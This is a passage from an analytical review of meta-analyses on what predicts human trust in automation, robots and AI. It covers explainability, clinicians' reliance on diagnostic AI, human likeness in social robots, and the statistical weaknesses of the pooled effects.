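Comparisons between existing groups also tend to produce large effects, because researchers often recruit people from the extremes. A study of age, for example, might recruit only students and pensioners. If a trait correlates .16 with trust across a population, and both are normally distributed, comparing the top and bottom halves on that trait gives a d of about .26. Comparing the top and bottom quarters gives about .41, and the top and bottom sixths about .49. So a correlation of .16 and a g of .49, the two published averages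 for human factors, could describe the same relationship.

The signs of the correlations are a further complication, because personality scales, like comparisons of national cultures, have no natural direction. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* cites evidence that neurotic people are less likely to trust automation and extroverts more likely. If the neuroticism scale were reversed and called "emotional stability", its correlation with trust would change sign. Findings on age also conflict. The same paper cites a finding that older adults are more likely to trust automation, the opposite of the 2011 result for domestic robots.

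If Schaefer's team kept the signs of the correlations but entered the comparisons as positive numbers, effects like these would cancel out only among the correlations. Human factors would then look weak in the correlations and strong in the comparisons. It is uncertain whether the team did this, but the 2011 averages give some reason to suspect it.

Some human factors may affect whether people use automation without affecting their trust in it much. Self-confidence is one of the few operator characteristics that automation researchers have studied. In one experiment that Lewis and colleagues describe, trust depended on the system, for instance on whether it gave false diagnoses, while self-confidence depended on the operators' traits and experience, such as whether they had been responsible for accidents. An earlier study found that people used automation when they trusted it more than they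 trusted themselves, but this pattern did not appear in the later experiment, which used a more autonomous system.

### Automation factors in surveys and in experiments

The correlation of .41 for automation factors probably overestimates how much changing the machine would change trust. If everyone in a survey has used the same machine, their ratings of its reliability can differ only because they had different experiences with it or judged the same experience differently. The correlation between those ratings and trust then reflects differences between people, even though the analyst classifies it as an automation factor. A general liking for the machine can inflate the correlation further. Correlations with age and gender are less prone to this inflation, because people's opinion of the machine doesn't affect how they report their age or gender.

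Even if nobody's answers are biased, ratings of reliability should correlate more strongly with trust than the machine's real accuracy does. Trust responds to the reliability that people perceive, which ratings measure directly. Participants in an experiment may not notice that a machine is right 95 percent of the time rather than 85. But designers control the real accuracy, so the experiments are better evidence for them.

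But the experimental figure of .53 averages the effects of changes of very different strengths, and the results of single experiments depend heavily on the details. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) summarises an experiment by De Vries and colleagues in which a high error rate in an automated route planner lowered trust, as expected. Results for sudden faults are more mixed. Lewis and colleagues report that small faults had minimal effect, large ones lowered trust and slowed its recovery, and faults of varying size damaged trust more than large constant ones. Distrust spread to other functions of the faulty subsystem but not to independent subsystems, even similar ones.

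The measured effect also depends on when trust is measured. When Lee and Moray exposed people to continual faults, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered while the faults continued. Measuring trust after the second trial, or long after the sixth, would have shown a smaller effect than measuring it after the sixth. In a meta-analysis that takes a single difference from each experiment, these results would look like conflicting estimates of the effect, although they may only be measurements from different points on one curve.

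The level of automation is how much of the work the machine does without the person. Lewis and colleagues suggest that more automated systems may earn less trust because they are more complex and harder to understand, but they call the evidence limited. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which unexpected behaviour by a robot reduced trust less when the robot explained its decisions. The paper concludes from this that errors reduce trust less at lower levels of automation. That does not follow, because a machine can explain its decisions without giving the user control over any of them.

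### The change since 2011

The 2011 average for human factors in group comparisons was −.02, so .49 looks like a reversal. The wider search may have supplied the research that had been missing.

A different treatment of signs could have produced most of the change from −.02 to .49, without any new evidence about users. The old average of −.02 came from two effects. If the minus sign is dropped from the study of age, their simple average is about .44, and weighting them by their likely sample sizes gives .53. The 2016 figure falls between the two, though this may well be a coincidence, because the new average draws on a larger body of work. The correlations for human factors moved much less, from .09 to .16.

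## The follow-ups on robots and AI, 2020 and 2021

Hancock and a new team updated the 2011 meta-analysis, the first on robots, in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2020). Four of the five authors then turned to AI, which no earlier meta-analysis had treated separately. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 65 articles. Both papers appeared online first in the journal *Human Factors*, then in print in 2021 and 2023. Both report that characteristics of the user predict trust, although the 2011 team had found little evidence of this. The abstracts name significant factors but give no average effects, so they don't show how much each factor mattered.

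### What changed for robots

The new team kept the three categories of antecedent but renamed "environmental" as "contextual", and included every qualifying article on trust in robots. Some of the newer research filled gaps in the 2011 data, such as whether people trust a faulty robot. The update also cites experiments on a robot's gaze and on lights that show what a robot is doing.

Two later works describe the results in more detail than the abstract does. Zafrani (2022), in *Between Fear and Trust*, a doctoral thesis on older adults and assistive robots, reports that the update extends the 2011 findings without contradicting them. The robot's performance and attributes still have the strongest influence, but several human factors are now significant too. Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, summarise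 the update in the same way. The table compares the human factors Zafrani lists with their place in the 2011 analysis.

| Factor | In 2011 | In the 2020 update |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | human factor, with data | significant |
| Comfort with robots | human factor, with data | significant |
| Expertise | human factor, no data | significant |
| Culture | environmental factor, with data | significant |
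| Performance expectancy | not in the model | new and significant |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | not in the model | new and significant |

The abstract confirms the contextual category as well, but neither Zafrani nor Koren and colleagues name a contextual factor that became significant.

A factor can become statistically significant just because more studies have been done. In the 2011 correlations, human factors averaged .09 across seven studies, with a recalculated margin of error of about .28. If the true average were .16, the 2016 figure for automation, and studies varied as much as they did in 2011, seven studies would still give a margin of .28, and the result would not be significant. With 22 studies, the margin would fall just below .16, and the result would be significant. So 15 more studies could make human factors a "significant predictor" even if their effect on trust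 had not changed. This is probably a large part of what happened between 2011 and 2020, and it fits the 2011 team's view that the weak result came from missing research.

The two new factors, performance expectancy and satisfaction with an interaction, need a different caution. Performance expectancy is a person's belief that a machine will help them perform better. This is close to Lee and See's definition of trust, so people make nearly the same judgement when they answer questions about either. Satisfaction depends partly on what the robot did, but people who already trust a robot may be more satisfied for that reason. Both factors are opinions a person holds about the robot, so either could be classed under the person or the robot. Yu's (2025) thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, includes a later meta-analysis of trust in AI and puts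 performance expectancy under the machine's performance. If performance expectancy correlates strongly with trust, as its definition suggests it should, whichever category contains it will look more important.

There is a similar problem with culture, which the 2011 team filed under the environment but Zafrani lists among user characteristics. If the update moved culture to the human factors, some of their gain came from relabelling old results.

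Readers should be careful with second-hand reports of the update's averages. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, checks a computer model of such teams against a table of correlations that the paper attributes to the update. The table gives an r of .60 for robot performance, .45 for robot attributes, and between .17 and .27 for the four human and contextual groups. That order is plausible, but the paper describes the meta-analysis as covering 69 studies with 7,769 participants in one place and 142 studies with 7,458 participants in another. The second pair of figures is the sum of the table's six rows, which counts a study twice if it contributed to two rows. Double counting can only make a total too large, so it can't explain why 7,458 is smaller than 7,769.

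Kalluri also reports a correlation of .45 for transparency, warmth and communication, with the same confidence interval for all three. This is the table's average for all robot attributes, not a separate result for any of the three.

### Which studies of AI qualified

Kaplan and colleagues analyzed AI separately because they thought people might trust it differently. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that trust might differ because AI is complex and found everywhere, whereas older automation is more static and predictable, and robots work in specific roles and places.

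Hancock presented the six inclusion criteria at a workshop of the US National Academies in July 2021, in slides titled *Trust in AI*. An article qualified if it met all of them:

1. It came from a peer-reviewed journal or the proceedings of a conference.
2. At least one of its analyses had trust in AI as the dependent variable, meaning the outcome.
3. It reported enough to calculate an effect size, for example a correlation, a percentage, or means with standard deviations.
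4. Its participants did not come from a vulnerable population, such as medical patients or people under 18.
5. It was in English or had an English translation.
6. Its data had not already entered the analysis through another publication.

The sixth rule guards against the double counting that seems to have happened in 2011. The first rule excludes unpublished dissertations, such as the one by Ross that supplied most of the 2011 evidence on reliability. Dissertations are one of the places where null results still get reported, so an analysis limited to journals and conferences is more exposed to publication bias.

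The second rule is looser than its 2011 counterpart, which required an experimental manipulation. Under the new wording, a survey qualifies if the researchers used ratings of an AI system to predict trust in it. The fourth rule limits who the results describe, so they may not apply to patients who use a hospital's chatbot or children who use a tutoring program. Misplaced trust could be particularly harmful to these groups.

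### What counted as AI before 2021

The six criteria do not define AI. Kaplan and colleagues sorted the technology into four common uses: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms (programs with no body). They then examined the type of AI as a possible moderator.

Researchers in those years used "AI" for many kinds of systems. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust* (2020) uses "AI" and "automation" interchangeably for algorithms that carry out a task and present the result to a person, who can accept or reject it. The AI in that study had no human-like features. *An empirical investigation of trust in AI in a Chinese petrochemical enterprise* (2021) reviews earlier work on trust in AI and lists robots, conversational assistants, news recommenders, speech recognition, assistants in cars, and programs that interpret medical images. Most of these did one kind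 of task. Kaplan and colleagues' article went online in May 2021, so it includes no studies of ChatGPT or the assistants that followed it.

Under the 2020 definition, the automated aid in Ross's dissertation would be AI, though Hancock's first team counted it as a robot. Yu uses "AI" more strictly, only for systems that learn and adapt, which excludes algorithms that follow fixed rules. This distinction is sensible for engineers but may matter less for research on trust, since participants often cannot tell whether a program learns and know only what the researcher has told them.

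Both follow-ups cover robots, so they may include some of the same experiments. The two analyses also share four authors and a scheme of categories. Their agreement that human factors matter is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analyses would be.

### What predicted trust in AI

Every category that Kaplan and colleagues examined was a significant predictor of trust: the user's characteristics and abilities, the AI's performance and attributes, and the context of the task. Their abstract singles out reliability and anthropomorphism, which here means human likeness. According to McGrath and colleagues, the factors with a particularly strong influence were these:

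- Human: competence, expertise, culture and gender.
- AI: performance, reliability, human-centred language, anthropomorphism, and behaviour that people perceive as transparent.
- Context: the level of risk and how long the person and the AI have worked as a team.

The contextual results add to the 2016 analysis of automation, which had too few studies to pool any on context. McGrath and colleagues contrast the human and contextual findings with the 2011 results and infer that the antecedents of trust differ between technologies. The robot update weakens part of that argument, because human factors also became significant for robots once more studies were available.

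A factor could count as a "significant predictor" based on comparisons between groups, correlations, or both. A diagram in Hancock's slides marks which of these researchers had tested for each factor and where the result was significant. Because correlations alone could qualify a factor, its inclusion in the model does not show that changing it would change trust.

Yu's meta-analysis gives the effect sizes missing from the abstract, but for a different set of studies. Yu pooled 592 effects from 104 articles published up to April 2023, excluded generative AI, and used the Hunter and Schmidt method with a correction for unreliable questionnaires. The table shows the factors closest to those McGrath and colleagues list. Its last column gives the estimated standard deviation of the true correlation across settings.

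| Factor | Corrected r with trust | 95% confidence interval | Spread of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's performance | .24 | .18 to .30 | .25 |
| Human likeness | .32 | .22 to .42 | .25 |
| Transparency | .26 | .21 to .31 | .20 |
| Experience with AI | .20 | .09 to .31 | .26 |
| Experience with the task | .08 | .00 to .16 | .09 |
| Gender | .04 | includes zero | .08 |
| Risk of the task | .03 | includes zero | .20 |

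These figures support Kaplan and colleagues on performance, human likeness and transparency. They also show how much the results depend on the setting. If the true correlations for performance follow a bell curve with a mean of .24 and a standard deviation of .25, the correlation would be negative in about one setting in six, meaning that better performance went with less trust. That seems implausibly often. Some of the spread may come from combining different things under "performance", which in Yu's scheme includes accuracy, consistency and ease of use.

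Gender and risk look much weaker than in McGrath and colleagues' summary, and the spread of correlations across studies suggests a different reason for each. For gender, nearly all the true correlations would lie between about −.12 and .20, so men and women differ little in their trust in nearly any study. For risk, the range is −.36 to .42. Risk may therefore matter a good deal in particular settings, raising trust in some and lowering it in others, while its average effect stays near zero. Kaplan and colleagues could have found a strong effect of risk in a smaller set of studies where the effects happened to run mostly in the same direction.

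Yu also separates experiments from correlational studies. The corrected correlation between the AI's performance and trust is .36 (confidence interval .25 to .47) in correlational studies but only .15 (.09 to .20) in experiments. The 2016 figures for automation differed in the same direction, perhaps for the same reasons. For a designer who plans to improve a system's accuracy, .15 is the safer guide.

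The result for human likeness also needs care. Yu's average falls from .32 to .28 without one outlying study, which is still respectable. But *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found mixed results in four experiments that varied human-like qualities. A mismatch between an assistant's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour, and explanations in a human-like style did no better than others. Describing the system in human terms affected whether people took its advice, but only when the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed. In another experiment, warmth increased trust more than competence did when the chatbot was human-like, but competence had the larger effect when it was machine-like. The clearest positive result was only a correlation. Among people who already used a virtual assistant, those who saw it as more human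 also trusted its integrity more.

### Thin evidence and possible misuse

In slides presenting the AI results in 2021, Hancock called rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and added that a meta-analysis is only as useful as the studies in it. Hancock named teamwork between people and AI, and the effects of context, as perhaps the most neglected topics. The contextual findings, which were the main novelty, are therefore also among the least secure. Hancock wanted to add more studies to stabilise the results, but noted that this work lacked funding. Hancock also described reliability as still critical to trust in AI, but questioned how it could be measured objectively. Without such a standard, researchers can measure how much people trust a system but can't tell whether they trust it too much.

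The findings could also be misused. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that some factors that influence trust have no bearing on how well the AI performs. Human likeness is the obvious example. In their abstract, they offer the results to designers who want to "elicit higher or lower levels of trust, as they require", whereas the abstract of the robot update refers to promoting appropriate levels. According to Hancock's slides, the model can increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems".

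The maker of a fraudulent financial chatbot has no reason to improve its advice, but can easily give it a friendly manner and a human name. If these features work, people will trust the chatbot more than they should, though the mixed experiments on human likeness suggest that the maker could not count on a large effect. An honest designer could use the same findings to reduce overtrust, by removing human-like features from a system that people already trust too much.

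## Explanations and trust: a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies

Many AI systems give answers without reasons, and even their developers often can't say how a system reached a particular answer. Explainable AI methods supply reasons that a person can follow. A medical program might outline the part of an image that most affected its diagnosis, and a lending program might list the facts that lowered an applicant's score. A common argument for these methods is that people will trust a system more if they can see its reasons. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a weak positive correlation between explainability and trust, averaging about .20.

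### What went into the average

Atf and Lewis found 1,305 records: 510 in Scopus, 493 in Web of Science and 302 in the database of the engineering society IEEE. They dropped studies that used incorrect statistical methods or left out figures such as sample size, means, variances, correlations or questionnaire reliability. Qualitative and mixed studies also had to report statistics.

The 90 remaining studies varied in method, presentation and topic. Thirty used methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to an answer without looking inside the model. Another 25 used models simple enough for people to read directly, and 20 used visualisations. Forty presented the explanations in interactive dashboards and 25 in prose. Twenty-two studies focused on transparency and bias in algorithms, 18 on interface design, and 17 on data governance and ethics. "Explainability"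 may therefore mean a reason for one answer in some studies and general openness about a system in others.

Sixty studies measured the outcome, trust, with questionnaires, and 30 used interviews or observation. Interviews don't normally produce a correlation, so the results from a third of the studies probably had to be converted before they could be included in the average.

### How firm the correlation is

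The random-effects average is .196, with a 95 percent confidence interval of .174 to .218. The fixed-effect average is .204 (.194 to .214). In the text, Atf and Lewis give a slightly different random-effects average of .194, with an interval of .174 to .210. The discrepancy is too small to matter in practice, but the first set is more believable because its numbers are consistent with each other. Working backwards from that set gives a total of about 35,000 participants.

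A correlation of .196 means that explainability and trust share about 4 percent of their variation. It converts to a d of 0.40 for two groups of equal size.

Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78 percent and a τ² of .009, and call the heterogeneity pronounced. The τ² is more informative because it shows how much the true correlations vary, with a standard deviation of about .095. The formula given earlier then yields a prediction interval of roughly .01 to .37, which the paper does not include. In a new, similar study, explainability could have almost no relation to trust or a fairly strong one, but a negative relation would be unusual.

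Yu's meta-analysis of trust in AI gives a similar average but a wider spread. Its correlation between transparency and trust is .26 after correction for unreliable questionnaires, and would be about .21 without it if both scales had a reliability of .80. The true correlations vary about twice as much as those of Atf and Lewis, so transparency would be associated with less trust in about one setting in ten.

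To check for publication bias, Atf and Lewis used a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. If journals reject small studies with weak results, one side of the plot has a gap. They judged their plot symmetrical and added that most points fell inside the funnel. The share of points inside has little bearing on bias, because it depends mainly on how much the true effects vary. A better sign is that the random-effects average, which gives small studies more weight, is slightly lower than the fixed-effect average, so small studies don't seem to have reported larger correlations. The plot can't rule out that weak results are missing from studies of every size, for instance because researchers who found nothing didn't report the figures required for inclusion.

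### Experiments and surveys in one number

Some researchers vary the explanations participants receive. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) is one example, though it is too recent to be among the 90. Thirty-four participants used an AI system that reviews computer code, once with full explanations, once in an intermediate condition, and once with limited explanations or none. Their mean trust was 3.99, 3.77 and 3.41 out of 5, respectively. The difference between the first and last conditions is a d of about 0.8, twice the pooled value. Because everyone used all three versions, participants could compare them and may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

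Other researchers ask people to rate how well they understand a system and how much they trust it, then correlate the two ratings. Everyone in these studies gets the same explanation, and only their opinion of it varies. The correlation may also be inflated because the same person gives both ratings, as described earlier.

Atf and Lewis group their studies by topic, algorithm, type of explanation and measure of trust, but they don't separate experiments from studies that manipulated nothing, or report an average for each. One statistic they looked for, composite reliability, is typical of questionnaire surveys, so surveys may well supply much of the data.

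A much larger count suggests that study design matters. Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, used a language model to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers. The most frequent cause-and-effect pair was transparency and trust, with 121 claims. Of the 103 claims based on uncontrolled observation, 94 (91 percent) reported that transparency increased trust. Of the 14 from controlled experiments, eight (57 percent) reported an increase and six reported no effect. The gap is large, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that these are counts of claims and that several can come from one paper. Some of the experiments that found no effect may also have been too small to detect a real one.

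A mixture of this kind could produce the published result. Suppose half of the 90 studies were experiments with a true correlation of .10, and half were surveys with a true correlation of .29. The average would be about .20 and the standard deviation about .095, which match what Atf and Lewis found. In that case, a designer who added explanations to a system should expect a d of about 0.2, half of what the pooled figure implies. This is only one possible mixture, and separate averages for the two designs would show whether it is right. Without those averages, Atf and Lewis claim too much when they write that explainability "does indeed bolster trust".

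### More trust, but no clear gain in accuracy

An experiment on skin cancer shows why higher trust is not enough. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The clinicians first worked alone, then with an AI system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the features the system had detected, such as black dots at the edge of the mole, and outlined them on the image.

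| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The accuracy figures average the success rates for melanomas and moles. The diagnosis alone accounted for nearly all the improvement. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, but raised trust by 17.5 percent.

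That last figure probably makes the change look larger than it was. The printed average trust scores rose from about 6.7 to 7.0, or 3 or 4 percent. The figures probably differ because Chanda and colleagues averaged the percentage changes for individual images. A rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100 percent, but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50. The explanations also came last, so some of the increase may be due to familiarity with the system.

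Accuracy barely changed because the clinicians became slightly more willing to accept the AI's diagnosis whether or not it was right. If the system was right on about 81 percent of the clinicians' images, as it was in a separate test, their agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80 to 82 percent. That would improve accuracy, but agreement with wrong diagnoses also rose, by 4.8 points, which cancelled much of the gain. The interval for that increase is −1.2 to 10.9, so the explanations may have done no harm. But they didn't noticeably help clinicians catch errors, as useful explanations should.

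The clinicians also trusted the system no less when it was uncertain. In the last phase, when they could see how certain it was, their average trust was 6.95 for its confident diagnoses and 6.96 for its uncertain ones. Trust was slightly higher when the system gave the same reasons that the clinician had given when working alone (a correlation of .09). But the system can give a familiar reason for a wrong diagnosis, because a harmless mole can have features that suggest melanoma.

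Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) describe a similar result in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. In one study, 41 physicians and pharmacists prescribed chemotherapy with the help of an AI system. They accepted its recommendations more often when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

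In another study that Rosenbacke and colleagues review, by contrast, explanations in the form of marks on X-ray images made physicians who were not radiologists more accurate without meaningfully affecting their trust in the AI or their confidence in their own diagnoses. A researcher who measured only trust would have missed this benefit.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Atf and Lewis distinguish trustworthiness from trust, which fits these results. Trustworthiness is how dependable a system is, while trust is a person's belief about the system, which may be mistaken. They advise designers to focus on trustworthiness, because designers can control it, even if users' trust doesn't follow immediately.

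They also distinguish "trust enforcement", which presents selected facts to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant facts and lets them decide. Their meta-analysis counts both as trust, so the .196 combines confidence gained from one-sided explanations with confidence reached by informed judgement. Someone who wants people to trust AI only when it deserves it would welcome the informed kind but worry about the kind gained from one-sided explanations.

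An explanation that helps people judge a system doesn't necessarily raise their average trust in it. If a program is right 80 percent of the time and its user already knows this, a perfect explanation would raise trust in the correct answers and lower it in the wrong ones, so the user's overall trust rating might hardly change. If the user had trusted the program too much, the rating should fall. Atf and Lewis quote a warning from Cynthia Rudin and colleagues that models people can understand "could also engender distrust".

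Yet they treat the weak correlation as a shortcoming and recommend adding ethical safeguards, user engagement and measures against bias to make trust more robust. These may be good ideas, but the meta-analysis did not estimate their effects. Explainability accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in trust, but this is not evidence that ethical safeguards account for more.

### Health care

Atf and Lewis give no separate result for health care or any other field. Two systematic reviews cover clinicians, but they count favourable and unfavourable studies rather than pooling effects. Rosenbacke and colleagues included ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation, and complex or incoherent ones could reduce trust. The evidence is poor. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had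 only two participants. Some of the favourable results also rest on clinicians' opinions about explanations. In one of the five favourable studies, 70 percent of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports more positive results. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and seven more had mixed results. In one study, trust fell because the system highlighted the wrong parts of the image. The review also reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. This seems to conflict with the melanoma experiment, but part of the difference may be due to what the studies compared. In one example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with AI assistance that included explanations. The AI's diagnosis, rather than its explanations,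 could account for much of that gain, as it did in the melanoma experiment.

### Pooled effects on performance

A fair test of explanations compares people given an AI's answer and an explanation with people given only the answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled such experiments, drawing on 27 articles in all. Participants had to choose between two options, and each saw only one version of the system, a rule that would exclude the melanoma experiment. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by g = 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). AI answers with explanations improved performance by g = 0.52 compared with no help.

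Even the average effect of 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger effects. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that show which inputs mattered, those that give similar examples, and those that show what would have changed the answer.

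Similarly, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a more favourable result when they pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI did better than people alone by a g of 0.53, and the advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). The explanation result comes from comparing different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say that it does not establish causes, so Haag's 0.09 is the better estimate of what an explanation adds to the same AI answer. It is less than a quarter of the 0.40 that Atf and Lewis's correlation implies for trust, although the gap would be smaller if surveys have inflated the trust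 figure.

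## Social robots: human likeness and the user's vulnerability

Social robots are robots that talk, gesture, make eye contact or express emotion. Many are designed with features such as a smile or a friendly voice, which, unlike an explanation, usually give the user no information about how the system reached its answer. The 2011 analysis of robots did not settle whether such features raise trust, because its average effects for robot attributes were close to zero in the correlational studies but fairly large in the experiments.

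### Children and robots

Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, pooled 20 studies of children aged 3 to 17, who typically spent about 15 minutes with a robot. Most of the robots were humanoid, and the most common was NAO, a small model that walks and talks.

Stower and colleagues separate two kinds of trust. Social trust is the belief that a robot will keep its word. Researchers measured it by asking children whether they would tell the robot a secret, or by recording how much the children told it about themselves, though that amount also depends on how talkative a child is. Competency trust is the belief that a robot is capable or reliable. Researchers measured it by whether a child accepted the robot's name for an unfamiliar object, followed its instructions or rated it as helpful. A third set of measures covered whether children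 liked the robot or thought they could be its friend.

Each effect compares a more human-like condition with a more robot-like one, so a positive d means that children trusted the more human-like version more. "Human-like" is a very broad category here, covering expressive behaviour, differences in the robot's body, and comparisons between a real person and a robot. Stower and colleagues also count a robot that makes mistakes as more human-like than one that doesn't, because earlier research found that people see faulty robots that way.

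They ran four models:

| Model | Outcome | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social trust alone | Social trust | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Competency trust alone | Competency trust | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |
| Both kinds of trust | Social trust | 0.18 | −0.05 to 0.40 |
| | Competency trust | −0.26 | −0.45 to −0.07 |
| Social trust and liking | Social trust | 0.18 | −0.19 to 0.54 |
| | Liking | −0.54 | −1.00 to −0.09 |

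The estimate for social trust is the same in all three models that include it, but the estimate for competency trust changes from positive to negative. The results for each type of comparison show where the change comes from. The competency trust figures below are from the model with both kinds of trust.

| Comparison | Social trust | Competency trust | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's behaviour | 0.25 (−0.08 to 0.59) | −0.31 (−0.52 to −0.09) | 0.10 (−0.26 to 0.45) |
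| Robot's embodiment | no data | −0.11 (−0.58 to 0.36) | −1.10 (−1.75 to −0.45) |
| Person or robot | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.38) | −0.22 (−0.68 to 0.24) | −1.01 (−1.60 to −0.42) |
| Errors or no errors | 0.69 (−0.17 to 1.55) | 0.20 (−0.43 to 0.83) | 0.29 (−0.49 to 1.06) |

The model of competency trust alone gives the same estimates as the joint model for behaviour, embodiment and person or robot, but its estimate for errors is 1.80 instead of 0.20. The published degrees of freedom also suggest that the joint model contains one fewer effect on competency trust. So the sign probably changed because a single, very large effect of errors was left out of the joint model, not because the joint analysis revealed anything new about human likeness.

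That effect is doubtful anyway, and may have the wrong sign. An estimate of 1.80 would mean that children thought a robot far more competent after it had made mistakes. But only two studies of errors measured competency trust. Stower and colleagues report that one found no consistent difference, and that in the other the robot lost credibility after giving a wrong hint.

Stower and colleagues present the −0.26 as tentative evidence that human-like attributes reduce trust in a robot's competence, but the evidence is weaker than "tentative" suggests. Only the behaviour component is clearly negative, and all three of its effects come from one study. The result for liking mostly reflects comparisons between robots and people. Children liked robots about one standard deviation more than they liked people in the same role, which doesn't show that they would like a robot better if it were less human-like.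 The figure for embodiment comes from a single comparison.

The paper also reports that younger children trusted robots' competence more, with a coefficient of −0.024 per year of age. This seems to be an artefact, because the model apparently has no intercept. Without one, the predicted effect has to be zero at age zero, so the coefficient is roughly the average effect of −0.26 divided by an age of about 11. It doesn't show whether the effect changes with age.

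Better statistics would not have helped much, because the experiments were too small. The median sample was 60 children in experiments where each child saw one version of the robot and 18 in those where each saw several. A researcher would need 491 children per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.18.

### Human-like features more generally

There is more evidence outside child studies, and it is a little more favourable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) pooled 44 effects of human-like or natural features on trust, from samples totalling 4,147 people. The average correlation is .14 if nine results reported only as "not significant" count as zero, and .17 without them. Both are equivalent to a d of roughly 0.3. The next table gives the results by type of feature. It shows weighted averages, but the intervals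 are for the unweighted averages, so they are not centred on the values shown.

| Feature | Effects | r, unreported results as zero | 95% interval | r, unreported results left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | .10 | −.04 to .15 | .12 |
| Voice | 8 | .13 | .06 to .26 | .13 |
| Face and gaze | 6 | .17 | .04 to .35 | .28 |
| Movement | 8 | .20 | just below 0 to .27 | .31 |
| Language | 7 | .22 | .12 to .33 | .22 |

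A human-like appearance has the smallest effect. Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that an almost human machine may seem eerie and that people may take a machine-like look as a sign of objectivity. The order of the other features is less certain. One of the seven language effects comes from comparing a robot that made no errors with one that did, which is a difference in performance rather than language. Leaving it out lowers the average for language from .22 to about .20.

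The effects also vary between studies. The standard deviation of the true correlations is about .09, calculated from the published heterogeneity and sample sizes, which gives a prediction interval of roughly −.05 to .32. A human-like feature would raise trust slightly in most settings, but in a few it would have no effect or lower trust.

Xu and colleagues included virtual characters, chatbots and voice assistants as well as robots, and found that human-like features had larger effects on trust when a robot was physically present. They tested seven moderators at once, so this result needs confirming. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of presence more directly, using studies that compared a robot in the room with one on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human-like or socially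 present the robot seemed, or in how engaged people were. But they did not analyse trust, and with 10 to 12 studies per outcome, the lack of a significant difference is weak support for their view that virtual robots are viable substitutes for physical ones.

*Talking body*, a paper on voice and appearance in artificial agents, reports two other meta-analyses that, like Xu and colleagues, found a positive effect of human likeness on trust. One covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants and found a medium-sized effect. The other covered service robots, chatbots and other AI, with about 11,000 participants.

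These findings provide little evidence about robots that look almost human. The "uncanny valley" hypothesis is that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a near-perfect copy suddenly repels them. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 131 ratings of robots from 49 studies and confirmed the initial rise in liking. It could not test for the fall because hardly any of the robots were human-like enough, with a median human-likeness rating of 2.6 out of 5. Liking a robot is also different from trusting it, since a child may be fond of a robot but not believe its answers.

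Human likeness therefore seems to increase trust a little on average, and speech, movement and facial cues seem to help more than body shape. It is much less certain whether the effect depends on the task. In the studies of children, the result for games reversed between models, as did the overall result for competency trust, for the same reason. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to disclose private information to an on-screen character when its face and voice did not match, so the effect of a human voice may vary between machines and may sometimes be harmful. Whether chatbots built on language models benefit from seeming human is a separate question.

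### What the user has to lose

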